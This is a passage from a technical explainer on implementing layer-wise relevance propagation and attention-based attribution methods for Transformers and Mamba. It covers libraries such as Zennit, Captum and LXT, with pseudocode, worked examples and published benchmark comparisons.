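Transformers are not the only recent architecture that has needed new rules. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running state hₜ:

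hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The matrices Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the input, as attention weights do. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from gradient×input and found three places where it fails to conserve relevance: the step that uses these matrices, the SiLU activation function, and a gate that multiplies the step's output.

The repairs combine ideas from CP-LRP and AttnLRP. They treat the three matrices as constants, as CP-LRP does with attention weights. SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input, and treating the sigmoid as a constant gives the identity rule. For the gate, the repairs split the relevance equally between the two factors. On a language model and a vision model, the relevances then added up to nearly the output score, and biases accounted for the remaining difference.

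They also tried giving all the gate's relevance to one factor, but the equal split worked better. The opposite was true for LSTMs, whose gates use a sigmoid. A sigmoid doesn't return zero for an input of zero, which may have made the equal split unstable. Mamba's gate doesn't have this property because it uses SiLU, which returns zero for an input of zero.

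## What code does LRP require from the programmer?

For an ordinary layer, LRP takes only a few lines of code. Samek and colleagues use one four-step routine for LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ in linear and convolutional layers. In pseudocode:

```
def relprop(layer, a, R):
    copy = modify_weights(layer)   # for LRP-γ: w + γ·max(0, w)
    z = copy(a) + eps              # 1. forward
    s = R / z                      # 2. divide
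    c = backward(copy, a, s)       # 3. backward
    return a * c                   # 4. multiply
```

Here `a` holds the activations entering the layer and `R` holds the relevance of its outputs. The forward step computes each neuron's total without applying the nonlinear function. Dividing the relevance by that total gives a ratio sⱼ for each output neuron j. The backward step multiplies these ratios by the weights and adds them up, which gives Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ for each lower neuron i. The last step multiplies this sum by the lower neuron's activation.

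In the lower layer of the example network without biases, the activations are 1 and 2 and the relevances are 6 and −1. Dividing the relevances by the totals, 3 and 1, gives ratios of 2 and −1. The backward step gives 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0 for x₁ and 1·2 + (−0.5)·(−1) = 2.5 for x₂, and multiplying by the inputs gives 0 and 5, as before. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, the incoming relevances are 5.45 and −0.45 and the copy has different weights, but the same code returns the 1.21 and 3.79 found earlier.

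Automatic differentiation provides the backward step, so the programmer doesn't need to write separate code for it for each type of layer. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, which describes an LRP package for the Julia language, compares this with writing out the layer's weight matrix. A convolution's matrix is huge and mostly zeros, and a pooling layer's matrix can depend on the input. A framework's backward pass multiplies by the matrix without building it.

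The bounded-input rule for pixels needs three forward computations. The pixel values go through the original weights, the lowest possible values through the positive weights, and the highest possible values through the negative weights. The routine subtracts the second and third results from the first and then continues as before.

A sequential network such as VGG-16 needs only a loop around this routine:

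```
acts = [x]
for layer in layers:
    acts.append(layer(acts[-1]))

R = acts[-1] * selected_class      # zero for all other classes
for i in reversed(range(len(layers))):
    R = relprop(layers[i], acts[i], R)
```

A layer here includes its ReLU, which passes relevance back unchanged. The forward pass stores every layer's activations because the backward pass needs them.

### Why the loop fails when a network branches

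The loop works only if each layer gets its input solely from the layer before it. This isn't true of ResNet-50, whose blocks compute x + F(x), where F is a short stack of layers. The value x goes both into F and straight to the addition, and a plain list of layers doesn't record these two routes. On the way back, the program has to divide the relevance of the sum between the routes, propagate one part through F, and add the two results at x before continuing to earlier layers.

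One solution is to describe the branches explicitly. Julia-XAI does this with special containers for parallel paths and skip connections, which mirror the containers used to build the model. Samek and colleagues instead recommend reusing the framework's own backward pass for branching networks. That pass already goes through the operations in the right order, and when several operations use the same value, it adds up the gradients they pass back. LRP needs to add up relevance in the same way, so the programmer only has to change what each operation passes back.

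In PyTorch, a programmer can implement LRP by attaching hooks to modules or replacing operations with custom functions. A newer approach, used by LXT's efficient mode, rearranges the forward pass so that gradient×input gives the relevance.

### Hooks that replace a module's gradient

Zennit is a PyTorch library for LRP and related methods. As Zennit's *Writing Custom Rules* explains, a hook stores the module's input during the forward pass. When the backward pass reaches the module, the hook receives the relevance of the output, carries out the division, and returns the result in place of the gradient. Modules closer to the network's input treat this result as an ordinary gradient. At the end, the variable where PyTorch normally stores the input's gradient contains the input's relevance.

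To add a rule to Zennit, a programmer specifies only the parts that differ from the defaults, such as how to modify the weights or combine the results. The defaults alone give LRP-ε. For non-negative inputs, the z⁺-rule needs one change, setting negative weights and the bias to zero.

In Zennit, composites assign the rules to layers. The programmer lists pairs such as "convolution, z⁺-rule" and "dense layer, LRP-ε", and Zennit attaches a copy of the rule to every matching layer and removes it afterwards. With a ready-made composite, explaining a VGG-16 prediction takes about a dozen lines of code, including loading the model.

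Some models also need canonization, which Zennit does with canonizers that temporarily change the model. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes one that merges batch normalisation into a neighbouring linear layer. Another, for ResNet, does this and also replaces every residual addition with a Sum module, so that a composite can assign a rule to the addition. The documentation warns against saving the model's weights while a canonizer is active, since the file would contain the altered weights.

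A canonizer for one architecture may not work for another. DenseNet is an image classifier in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. In it, several batch normalisation layers connect to several linear layers, so the usual merging is impossible. A Zennit user reported on GitHub that DenseNet did not work correctly without its own canonizer.

Captum, the PyTorch project's general library of attribution methods, also implements LRP with hooks. By default, it applies LRP-ε to linear layers, two-dimensional convolutions and batch normalisation, several kinds of pooling, and a special addition module. It also accepts ReLU, tanh and dropout. LRP-ε nearly reproduces gradient×input on a ReLU network. To use LRP-γ or a composite, the programmer has to set the rule on each module.

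### What happens at an unsupported layer

Captum stops with an error if it finds a module without a rule, and the message gives the module's type. It has no default rules for LayerNorm, GELU or softmax modules, so LRP won't run on a Transformer that contains them until the programmer supplies rules.

When a module has no rule, Zennit uses the module's ordinary gradient. If the lower layer of the worked network had no rule, Zennit would multiply the incoming relevances of 6 and −1 by the layer's weights. x₁ would get 6·1 + (−1)·2 = 4 and x₂ would get 6·1 + (−1)·(−0.5) = 6.5, for a total of 10.5 instead of 5. These numbers are neither relevance nor gradient×input, but the heatmap they produce might still look reasonable.

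For a few operations, the ordinary gradient is the right rule. Max-pooling, concatenation, cropping and slicing only select or rearrange numbers, so their gradients return each output number's relevance to the input number it was copied from. Raising an error for every operation without a rule would therefore produce many false alarms, but giving no warning is more dangerous for someone who doesn't know the model's code well.

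Julia-XAI instead applies the four-step routine to any new layer type the user registers, using automatic differentiation for the backward step. This gives the correct LRP-ε result if the layer is linear. A nonlinear layer may still need its own rule, because its output doesn't always equal the sum of its inputs times their derivatives.

### Why modules are not enough

Hooks attach to modules, but much of a Transformer's code is plain arithmetic on tensors. Zennit's *Getting started* states that the library works only on models built strictly from PyTorch modules, including their activation functions. A residual connection in a Transformer is usually a line such as `hidden_states = hidden_states + residual`. This line calls no module, so no hook runs, and Captum raises no error because it checks only modules.

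The addition then keeps its ordinary gradient, which passes the full incoming number to both terms. If the terms are 3 and 1 and their sum has a relevance of 4, each term gets 4, whereas LRP-0 would assign them 3 and 1. The total relevance doubles at every residual addition. LLaMA 2-7b has 32 blocks with two such additions each, so even if every other operation conserved relevance, the total would grow by a factor of 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹).

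With Captum, the programmer can replace the plus sign with Captum's addition module. Zennit can attach a rule to its own Sum module, but only if the model contains that module. Zennit users ran into these limits with Transformers. Zennit's *Issues* include requests from 2023 for help with vision Transformers and their classifier heads, and one from Achtibat for modules with several inputs.

Achtibat and colleagues later released their own library, LXT, alongside AttnLRP. Its explicit version, which they used for their original experiments, relies on custom autograd functions. Such a function pairs a forward computation with a backward computation written by the programmer. The forward part returns the same numbers as the PyTorch operation it replaces, and the backward part returns relevance. For a linear layer, it looks roughly like this:

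```
forward(x, W, b):
    z = W·x + b
    save x, W, z
    return z

backward(R):
    return x * (Wᵀ · (R / (z + eps)))
```

These are the same four steps, except that the ordinary forward pass has already computed z. The version in LXT's documentation adds ε without the factor sign(z), so it moves a small negative total towards zero instead of away from it. Its default ε is 10⁻⁶, so the difference matters only for totals of about that size.

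A custom function can replace any operation, whether or not the operation has its own module, but the programmer has to call it. The residual line becomes `hidden_states = add2(hidden_states, residual)`, where `add2` applies LRP-ε to a sum of two tensors. The programmer has to replace every operation whose gradient differs from the propagation rule. Any operation they miss keeps its ordinary gradient, as in Zennit. For their demonstrations, the developers edited copies of the model code in the `transformers` library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes open models.

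LXT's *On-the-fly Modifications* describes a way to automate part of this work. A PyTorch tool called torch.fx records the model's operations as a graph, and LXT replaces every addition or softmax in it. LXT can also list the operations it found, which helps the programmer spot any without a rule. However, torch.fx can't record every model, and the user can't remove the replacements from a recorded model. This method is also incompatible with gradient checkpointing, a common way to save memory.

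### One block of a LLaMA-style model

LLaMA and similar models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries without subtracting their mean. Their feed-forward layers contain a gate, which applies SiLU to the output of one linear map and multiplies the result by the output of a second. The table lists the changes needed for explicit AttnLRP, in the order they occur in a block, using the replacement functions in LXT.

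| Operation | Form in the code | What the programmer must change |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, before attention | Module with tensor arithmetic inside | Replace it with a version that uses the identity rule |
| Query, key and value maps | Three linear modules | Assign LRP-ε |
| Rotary position encoding | Bare products and sums | Use the identity rule for products with fixed numbers and LRP-ε for sums |
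| Product QKᵀ | Bare matrix product | Call a function that applies LRP-ε and halves the shares |
| Division by √d | Bare multiplication by a constant | Use the identity rule |
| Softmax | Function call | Call a function with AttnLRP's softmax rule |
| Product AV | Bare matrix product | Make the same change as for QKᵀ |
| Output map | Linear module | Assign LRP-ε |
| Residual addition | Bare sum | Call `add2` |
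| RMSNorm, before the feed-forward layer | Module with tensor arithmetic inside | Make the same change as for the first RMSNorm |
| Two linear maps, one for the gate | Linear modules | Assign LRP-ε |
| SiLU | Module | Assign the identity rule |
| Gate multiplied by signal | Bare product | Call a function that splits relevance equally |
| Final linear map | Linear module | Assign LRP-ε |
| Residual addition | Bare sum | Call `add2` |

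Hooks could handle the seven linear maps and SiLU, as well as the two RMSNorm modules if given a suitable rule. The other operations require editing the source code or using a tool such as torch.fx.

The division of the attention scores by √d also needs special handling. It only rescales the scores, so it should pass all their relevance on. In LLaMA 2-7b, d is 128, so the ordinary gradient of this step is about 0.088. Leaving the step unchanged would reduce the relevance reaching the queries and keys by a factor of more than 11.

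CP-LRP needs fewer changes because the softmax, the division by √d, QKᵀ and the rotary encoding need no rules once the programmer blocks relevance at the attention weights. The position-aware method of Bakish and colleagues needs more code than AttnLRP because it must also store the relevance of the rotary encoding in every layer.

Many models compute QKᵀ, the softmax and AV in a single fused function, which is faster and uses less memory. Explicit rules need access to the intermediate results, so the programmer has to switch to a version of attention that computes each step separately.

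After these changes, the remaining code is short. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* first converts the prompt into embedding vectors, because PyTorch can't differentiate with respect to integer token IDs. It then runs the model, selects a logit and starts the backward pass from it. Summing the relevance over the entries of each embedding vector gives one number per token.

For vision models, choosing the settings takes further work. Explicit LXT has no LRP-γ, so its example for OpenCLIP, a model that compares images with text, also uses Zennit for the linear and convolutional layers. The example tries three values of γ for the convolutional layers and five for the linear layers, then displays the 15 resulting heatmaps for the user to judge by eye. Judging by eye is convenient for a demonstration but risky in research, because the heatmap that looks best may not be the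 most faithful to the model.

### Maintenance, memory and licences

Programmers who edit a model's code have to update it as the original library changes. According to LXT, Hugging Face regularly updates its models in ways that break code depending on them. LXT's developers no longer maintain the explicit version, which includes ready-made LLaMA, T5 and Mixtral 8x7b models, and they ask contributors not to add more. They still maintain the efficient version, but it also needs a patch for each model family.

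LXT's developers tested version 2.1 with `transformers` 4.52.4, PyTorch 2.6.0 and Python 3.11, according to its package page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*. Other projects have moved to version 5 of `transformers`. For example, VeOmni, a framework that extends Hugging Face models, requires version 5.2.0, according to its guide *Support New Models*. VeOmni has also stopped patching models at run time and now generates modified model files in advance. LXT's patches may still work with version 5, but a user would have to check.

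LXT 2.1 lists LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision Transformers as supported. It lists Qwen 3 as experimental, with a warning that the model's attributions are "skewed toward first token". LXT's documentation lists Qwen 2 and 3 together without this warning, so a user who reads only that list could mistake the skew for a property of the prompt. The developers don't explain the skew, which could come from the patch, the propagation rules or the model itself.

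For GPT-2, they recommend contrastive explanations, which explain the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. So if a model is on the list, the code runs on it, but the standard settings may not give useful explanations.

LRP also needs memory to store activations from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. Gradient checkpointing reduces this by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches them. According to LXT's package page, memory grows with the square root of the number of layers, while computational complexity is constant, O(1). The O(1) must refer to the number of backward passes, since a single pass still takes longer in a deeper model.

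Explaining a prediction of Mixtral 8x7b with explicit LXT takes about 30 GB of graphics memory when using checkpointing and weights compressed to 4 bits each. The weights take up roughly 23 GB of this, since Mixtral has about 47 billion of them. The torch.fx method can't use checkpointing, so it is less suitable for large models, where automatic replacement would save the most editing.

Explicit LXT is also slower than it needs to be. Arras and colleagues implemented AttnLRP as a modified gradient×input and found it 1.8 to 2 times as fast as explicit LXT on a small BERT model and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. They explain that toolboxes such as Zennit and explicit LXT compute relevance separately at every layer, whereas their method changes only the nonlinear layers.

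Zennit uses the GNU Lesser General Public License, version 3 or later, and LXT uses the BSD 3-Clause License. According to LXT's package page, the BSD licence means that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. But the standard BSD 3-Clause text allows commercial use and doesn't mention patents, so any limit on commercial use would have to come from the patent itself. A patent on the method could also apply to code written from scratch, so companies should check the patent position before they use LRP in a product, whichever library they choose.

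### How to test an implementation

A missed operation often causes no error message, so a programmer needs another way to find it. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the model's biases to zero and checking that the relevances of the input tokens add up to the logit. If the rules conserve relevance and ε is small, the two numbers should nearly match. The altered model may make useless predictions, but that doesn't matter for testing the backward pass. An overlooked residual addition would make the total far too large.

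The biases include the shifts in normalisation layers. In batch normalisation they also include the stored means, which become part of a bias when a canonizer merges the layers. Low-precision number formats such as bfloat16 can add rounding errors, so the test should use a more precise format.

The expected total also depends on the value that the backward pass starts from. Explicit LXT's language-model examples start from the logit, but Zennit's examples and Julia-XAI start from a relevance of 1, so their totals should be 1. According to Captum's documentation, relevances add up to 1, but its code multiplies them by the output score before returning them. Captum can also return the difference between the output score and the total relevance, which makes the test easy to run.

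Alternatively, Zennit can leave the model unchanged and ignore the biases when it divides relevance, even though the model still uses them in the forward pass. In the worked network with a bias of 1, the first hidden neuron's relevance of 8 then splits into 2.67 and 5.33. The inputs receive 0.67 and 6.33, which add up to the output of 7. The result no longer equals gradient×input, because the bias's share has gone to the inputs.

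Correct AttnLRP code still fails the zero-bias test, because the constant term of the softmax absorbs relevance even when all the biases are zero. Explicit LXT provides both an AttnLRP and a CP-LRP composite for its models, so a programmer can check most of the code by running the test with CP-LRP. The programmer then needs to check the softmax rule separately against its formula.

Code for a conserving rule must produce the correct total, but it can do so even when the shares are wrong. Checking the total also can't reveal mistakes in how the code handles biases, such as a bug reported in Zennit in 2023, in which canonizers lost the bias relevance of batch normalisation. A useful second test is to apply LRP-0 to a small ReLU network with its biases intact and compare the result with gradient×input. The two should agree for every input feature, apart from rounding.

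## How do attention methods work with only a few hooks?

Attention methods can explain a Transformer without propagation rules by using its attention maps, which the model computes anyway. Each row of an attention map already resembles an explanation because it gives every token a weight. The simplest methods use only these maps, while the best-known later method also uses their gradients.

### Raw attention and rollout

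Raw attention takes the last layer's attention map, averages it over the heads, and shows the row for the token from which the model computes its answer. By the last layer, however, each token's vector mixes information from many tokens. A large weight on position 5 means the answer draws on the vector at position 5, which may contain little information about the word originally at that position.

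Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the verb following a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. They compared its attention weights with occlusion scores, which they obtained by replacing one word at a time with an unknown-word token. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, slightly negative in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last.

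Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the mixing back to the input. It assumes that half of each token's new vector comes from the residual connection and half from attention. It therefore replaces each layer's averaged map A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, and multiplies the results for all the layers. Take two tokens and two layers that both have the map

A = [[0.7, 0.3], [0.4, 0.6]]

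The matrix for one layer is [[0.85, 0.15], [0.2, 0.8]], and multiplying it by itself gives about [[0.75, 0.25], [0.33, 0.67]]. Rollout therefore attributes 75 per cent of the first token's final vector to the first input and 25 per cent to the second.

On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with occlusion from 0.29 to 0.71. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model that Abnar and Zuidema tested on film reviews, the correlation with input gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13, so neither method agreed much with the gradients.

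Rollout also loses information with depth because, like the z⁺-rule, it multiplies matrices that have no negative entries. In the example, the two tokens' weights on the first input differ by 0.65 after one layer and by 0.42 after two. After 12 such layers they would differ by less than 0.01, and both tokens would have nearly the same explanation. In a language model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout is biased towards early tokens in such models unless the user first corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to.

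Neither raw attention nor rollout depends on which output the user wants to explain. The model computes its attention maps before any class score, and both methods use nothing computed after them. A photograph of a cat and a dog therefore gets the same heatmap for "cat" as for "dog", and in a language model every candidate for the next word gets the same explanation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout because it directly shows how a model routes information, but notes that the result is the same whichever class scores highest.

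*AtMan* (2023), which introduces an explanation method based on manipulating attention, tried to adapt rollout to generative models. The adapted rollout appends the answer to the prompt and uses only the attention from the answer's positions. Its maps therefore depend on the answer's text, but still not on the probability the model assigns to it. On a question-answering dataset, the adapted rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan.

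Both methods also ignore the value vectors. In the earlier example of a head with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the second token contributed more to the output because its value was larger. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the token vectors change.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

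Before rollout appeared, researchers were already arguing about whether attention explains predictions, mostly using evidence from recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. In their experiments, neither was consistently true.

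On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before attention. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layers lower the correlation, since they mix information from all the words before attention assigns its weights.

They then kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and searched for very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 with both. They concluded that a heatmap of the original weights would be misleading if it suggested that "waste" was responsible for the prediction.

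Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. It produced weights for each review separately, without showing that any trained model would compute them. The search was also loosely constrained, because a two-class prediction is a single number and an average review in the dataset has 179 tokens. They also argue that even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be a good one.

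They therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but for a given change in the predictions, the attention moved less than in Jain and Wallace's search. To check whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, they used each set to guide a simpler network that processed each word on its own. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. Evidently, only the original weights contained information about which words mattered.

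The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to people, but they also say their results should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful account of how the model reached its prediction. LRP is meant to provide a faithful account, so by that standard both papers give reasons for caution about attention.

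*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the word, it gave 1.1 per cent of its attention to the word's mention in the instruction when it failed and 1.2 per cent when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6 per cent either way, so the attention weights did not help explain why the model failed.

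Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer of text classifiers, in order of estimated importance, until the predicted class changed. Ordering the items by attention weight usually required fewer removals than a random order. Ordering them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, or by the product of weight and gradient, often required far fewer than ordering by weight alone. The product was often slightly better than the gradient.

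### Multiplying attention by its gradient

In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiply each attention weight by its gradient in every layer of a Transformer. Their 2020 method multiplied the gradient by the attention weight's LRP relevance instead.

The program runs the model and saves the attention map A of every head. It then runs an ordinary backward pass from the chosen logit and saves the gradient ∇A, which contains the derivative of the logit with respect to each attention weight. For each layer, it multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads:

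Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

A matrix R starts as the identity and keeps track of how much each token has drawn on each input token. Going from the first layer to the last, the program updates it with

R ← R + ĀR

Suppose a model has one layer with one head, the attention map is the same as before, and

∇A = [[1, 2], [−1, 0.5]]

The entry-by-entry product is [[0.7, 0.6], [−0.4, 0.3]]. Setting the −0.4 to zero gives Ā = [[0.7, 0.6], [0, 0.3]], and adding the identity gives

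R = [[1.7, 0.6], [0, 1.3]]

If the model computes its answer from the first token, the first row is the explanation, and the second token's score is 0.6. The second token's attention weight is less than half the first token's, but the logit is twice as sensitive to it, so the products of weight and sensitivity are almost equal.

In code, the calculation takes a few lines:

```
R = identity(number_of_tokens)
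for A, grad_A in saved_maps:          # first layer to last
    A_bar = positive_part(A * grad_A).mean(over_heads)
    R = R + A_bar @ R
scores = R[0, 1:]                     # row of the first token
```

*Generic Attention-model Explainability*, an online walkthrough of the method, applies it to the image-text model CLIP. The backward pass starts from the score for how well an image matches the text "a bald man". Each attention map in CLIP's image half covers 50 tokens, one for classification and 49 for image patches. The classification token's row contains 49 patch scores, which the program arranges in a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges to fit the image.

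The gradient depends on the value vectors, which raw attention ignores, because the effect of changing an attention weight depends on the value it multiplies. If the score is the output of the head with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 1 and 6, the gradients for the two weights are 1 and 6. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.8 and 1.2, the same numbers that CP-LRP assigned to the two values.

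The agreement ends once there are more layers. The gradients come from an ordinary backward pass, without LRP's rules for normalisation or activation functions, and the method combines layers by multiplying matrices. Its scores don't add up to the logit, and their pattern can depend on the logit's scale. Doubling the logit doubles every Ā, which doubles an influence that passes through one attention layer but quadruples one that passes through two. Under LRP, all the relevances would double.

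### Hooks that read and hooks that replace

Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method is simpler than LRP because its hooks only copy values, whereas LRP hooks replace gradients. With the 2021 method, the model computes its output and gradients exactly as it would without hooks, and the new arithmetic happens afterwards. Chefer and colleagues write that their method needs only "a few simple hooks for the attention modules", whereas "LRP requires a custom implementation of all network layers", but Zennit and Captum implement LRP with hooks too.

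To use the 2021 method, the programmer doesn't need to know the model's activation function, its type of normalisation or how its code writes a residual addition, because automatic differentiation handles all of them. An oversight also does less damage than in LRP. If the programmer forgets to save one attention map, the result lacks that layer's contribution, but the other maps and gradients are still correct.

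The quoted claim is still too strong. It comes close to describing explicit AttnLRP, but LRP libraries handle linear and convolutional layers automatically.

### What the tests with and without LRP compared

Chefer and colleagues also claim that LRP is unnecessary for accuracy. They repeated the masking tests from their 2020 paper on the same Vision Transformer. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the 2021 method, which doesn't use LRP, scored 54.61 and the 2020 method scored 54.16 (higher is better). When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the scores were 17.32 and 17.03 (lower is better). Dropping LRP helped slightly in the first test and hurt slightly in the second. The same happened when they explained the correct class instead of the predicted one.

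They ran a more direct comparison on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. LXMERT processes the text and the image separately but exchanges information between them through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one and the keys and values from the other. They used 10,000 questions, removed either image tokens or text tokens in steps, and averaged the accuracy over those steps. The second row of the table shows the 2021 method with LRP added back.

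| Method | Image, least relevant first (higher is better) | Image, most relevant first (lower is better) | Text, least relevant first (higher is better) | Text, most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| 2021 method with LRP | 62.41 | 51.10 | 48.25 | 21.68 |
| 2020 method | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| LRP at the last attention map | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 |
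| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |

Adding LRP made three scores worse by less than one point each and left one unchanged, so it probably made little difference. On VisualBERT, which has no cross-attention, the 2021 method beat the 2020 method in three of four tests, by up to 3.1 points. Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP isn't worth the effort to implement.

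That conclusion is reasonable for their method, but it applies only to one narrow use of LRP. Both versions multiply together one matrix per attention layer and read the explanation from the product. They differ only in whether the gradient multiplies the attention weight or the LRP relevance of that weight. Neither version carries relevance all the way to the input, so the experiment doesn't show whether LRP alone would explain these models well. The experiment also used the propagation rules of 2020, before CP-LRP and AttnLRP existed.

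Another reason to expect similar results is that the version with LRP in effect multiplies each attention weight by its gradient about twice, while the version without LRP does so once. Both tend to give high scores to the same entries.

The 2021 method improved most over the 2020 method when Chefer and colleagues used heatmaps to outline the objects found by DETR, a detector in which an encoder processes the image and a decoder identifies objects. The average precision was 13.1 for the 2021 method and 7.2 for the 2020 method. But the 2020 method had no rules for cross-attention, so the researchers used only its last cross-attention map. The improvement is therefore evidence for the new method's cross-attention rules, but it provides little evidence about LRP.

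### What the method leaves out

Like the 2020 method, this one can't show evidence against an output, because it sets negative products to zero before averaging over the heads. This can also exaggerate positive evidence. If a token's product is 0.6 in one head and −0.6 in another, the two effects on the logit cancel to a first approximation, but the method averages 0.6 and 0 and gives the token 0.3.

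It also gives no scores to neurons outside attention, since R has one row and one column for each token, so it can't identify a feed-forward neuron like the one for cold that Achtibat and colleagues found with AttnLRP. Feed-forward layers affect its scores only through the gradients, and the update for R treats each token as if it passed through those layers unchanged.

Cross-attention needs equations of its own, so the method is less generic than the short program above suggests. For a model such as LXMERT, the program keeps four matrices: Rₜₜ and Rᵢᵢ within the text and the image, and Rₜᵢ and Rᵢₜ between them. The first two start as identity matrices and the others as zeros. Self-attention in the text updates both matrices that describe what text tokens have drawn on:

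Rₜₜ ← Rₜₜ + ĀRₜₜ

Rₜᵢ ← Rₜᵢ + ĀRₜᵢ

When the text attends to the image, the updates are

Rₜᵢ ← Rₜᵢ + R̄ₜₜᵀĀR̄ᵢᵢ

Rₜₜ ← Rₜₜ + ĀRᵢₜ

The equations for the image are the same, with the two subscripts swapped. The bar over R stands for a normalisation that subtracts the identity, divides each row by its sum, and adds the identity back. In the worked example, this turns R into [[1.54, 0.46], [0, 2]]. The normalisation is meant to give equal weight to a token's original content and the context it has gathered.

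This normalisation is a design choice, and the evidence for it is mixed. Leaving it out lowered the average precision on DETR from 13.1 to 11.7. On LXMERT's image tokens, leaving it out made the score worse when the least relevant tokens were removed first but better when the most relevant were removed first. Programmers also have to know in what order the model's attention layers run and which of the four matrices contains the relevance scores they need. In LXMERT the classification token belongs to the text, so its scores for the image are in Rₜᵢ.

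A language model with only self-attention needs just the single update for R. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 methods, lists residual connections and paths between modalities as recurring difficulties in explaining Transformers.

### Fused attention doesn't return the maps

Like explicit AttnLRP, attention methods don't work with fused attention, which processes the attention map in small blocks and never stores the whole map for a hook to copy. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for `transformers` 5.12, explains that all the library's attention implementations perform the same computation, but the basic one, `eager`, builds the full map in memory. The default is PyTorch's scaled dot-product attention (SDPA), one of the optimised alternatives.

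Setting `output_attentions=True` makes a model return its attention maps. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes them as one array per layer, containing the weights after the softmax for every head and every pair of tokens. But SDPA doesn't support this option. *Add support for sdpa*, the change that brought SDPA to BERT, made the model print a warning and fall back to `eager` when a user set the option. Other versions of the library have stopped with an error.

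Requests for attention maps can fail even when the model supports them. A bug in version 5 stopped CLIP from returning its maps until *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* corrected it. The safest approach is to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, or switch it later with `set_attn_implementation("eager")`, and then check that every layer has returned a map. The returned map must also be the same tensor that the model multiplies by the values, or the backward pass won't produce a gradient for it.

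The switch doesn't change what the model computes, apart from rounding, but it can take a lot of memory. LLaMA 2-7b has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens produces about 17 billion attention weights. At two bytes each, they take up 34 GB, more than twice as much as the model's parameters. Storing all the gradients would take another 34 GB. A program can avoid this by computing only the row of R it needs, starting from the last layer, and discarding each gradient after use.

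## Can LRP run without a rule written for every layer?

Explicit AttnLRP has to replace nearly every operation in a Transformer block, because it passes relevance backward and each operation needs a rule for dividing it among its inputs. Two methods now avoid most of this work. One changes a few operations in the forward pass so that an ordinary gradient, multiplied by the activations, equals the relevance. The other provides rules for basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, which a program applies wherever those operations occur in a network.

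### Relevance from a modified gradient

In a ReLU network, a neuron's relevance under LRP-0 equals its activation times its gradient. Modified gradient×input keeps this equation throughout the network and changes only the operations for which the equation would give the wrong rule.

Suppose an operation turns inputs xᵢ into outputs yⱼ, and the relevance of each output is yⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient that reaches it. The backward pass multiplies by the local derivatives, so input times gradient comes to

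Rᵢ = xᵢ Σⱼ gⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ/yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · Rⱼ

The expression in parentheses is the fraction of output j's relevance that input i receives. In a linear layer the derivative is wᵢⱼ, so the fraction is xᵢwᵢⱼ/yⱼ, which is LRP-0, and linear layers need no changes. Other operations must be rewritten so that the output stays the same but the derivative gives the fraction the rule requires. A stop-gradient makes this possible by keeping a value in the forward pass but treating it as a constant in the backward pass. Square brackets mark such values below.

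Arras and colleagues trace the strategy to a 2023 paper by Eberle and others, and MambaLRP also used it. In their 2025 comparison, Arras and colleagues give a proof for each rule and extend the method to AttnLRP.

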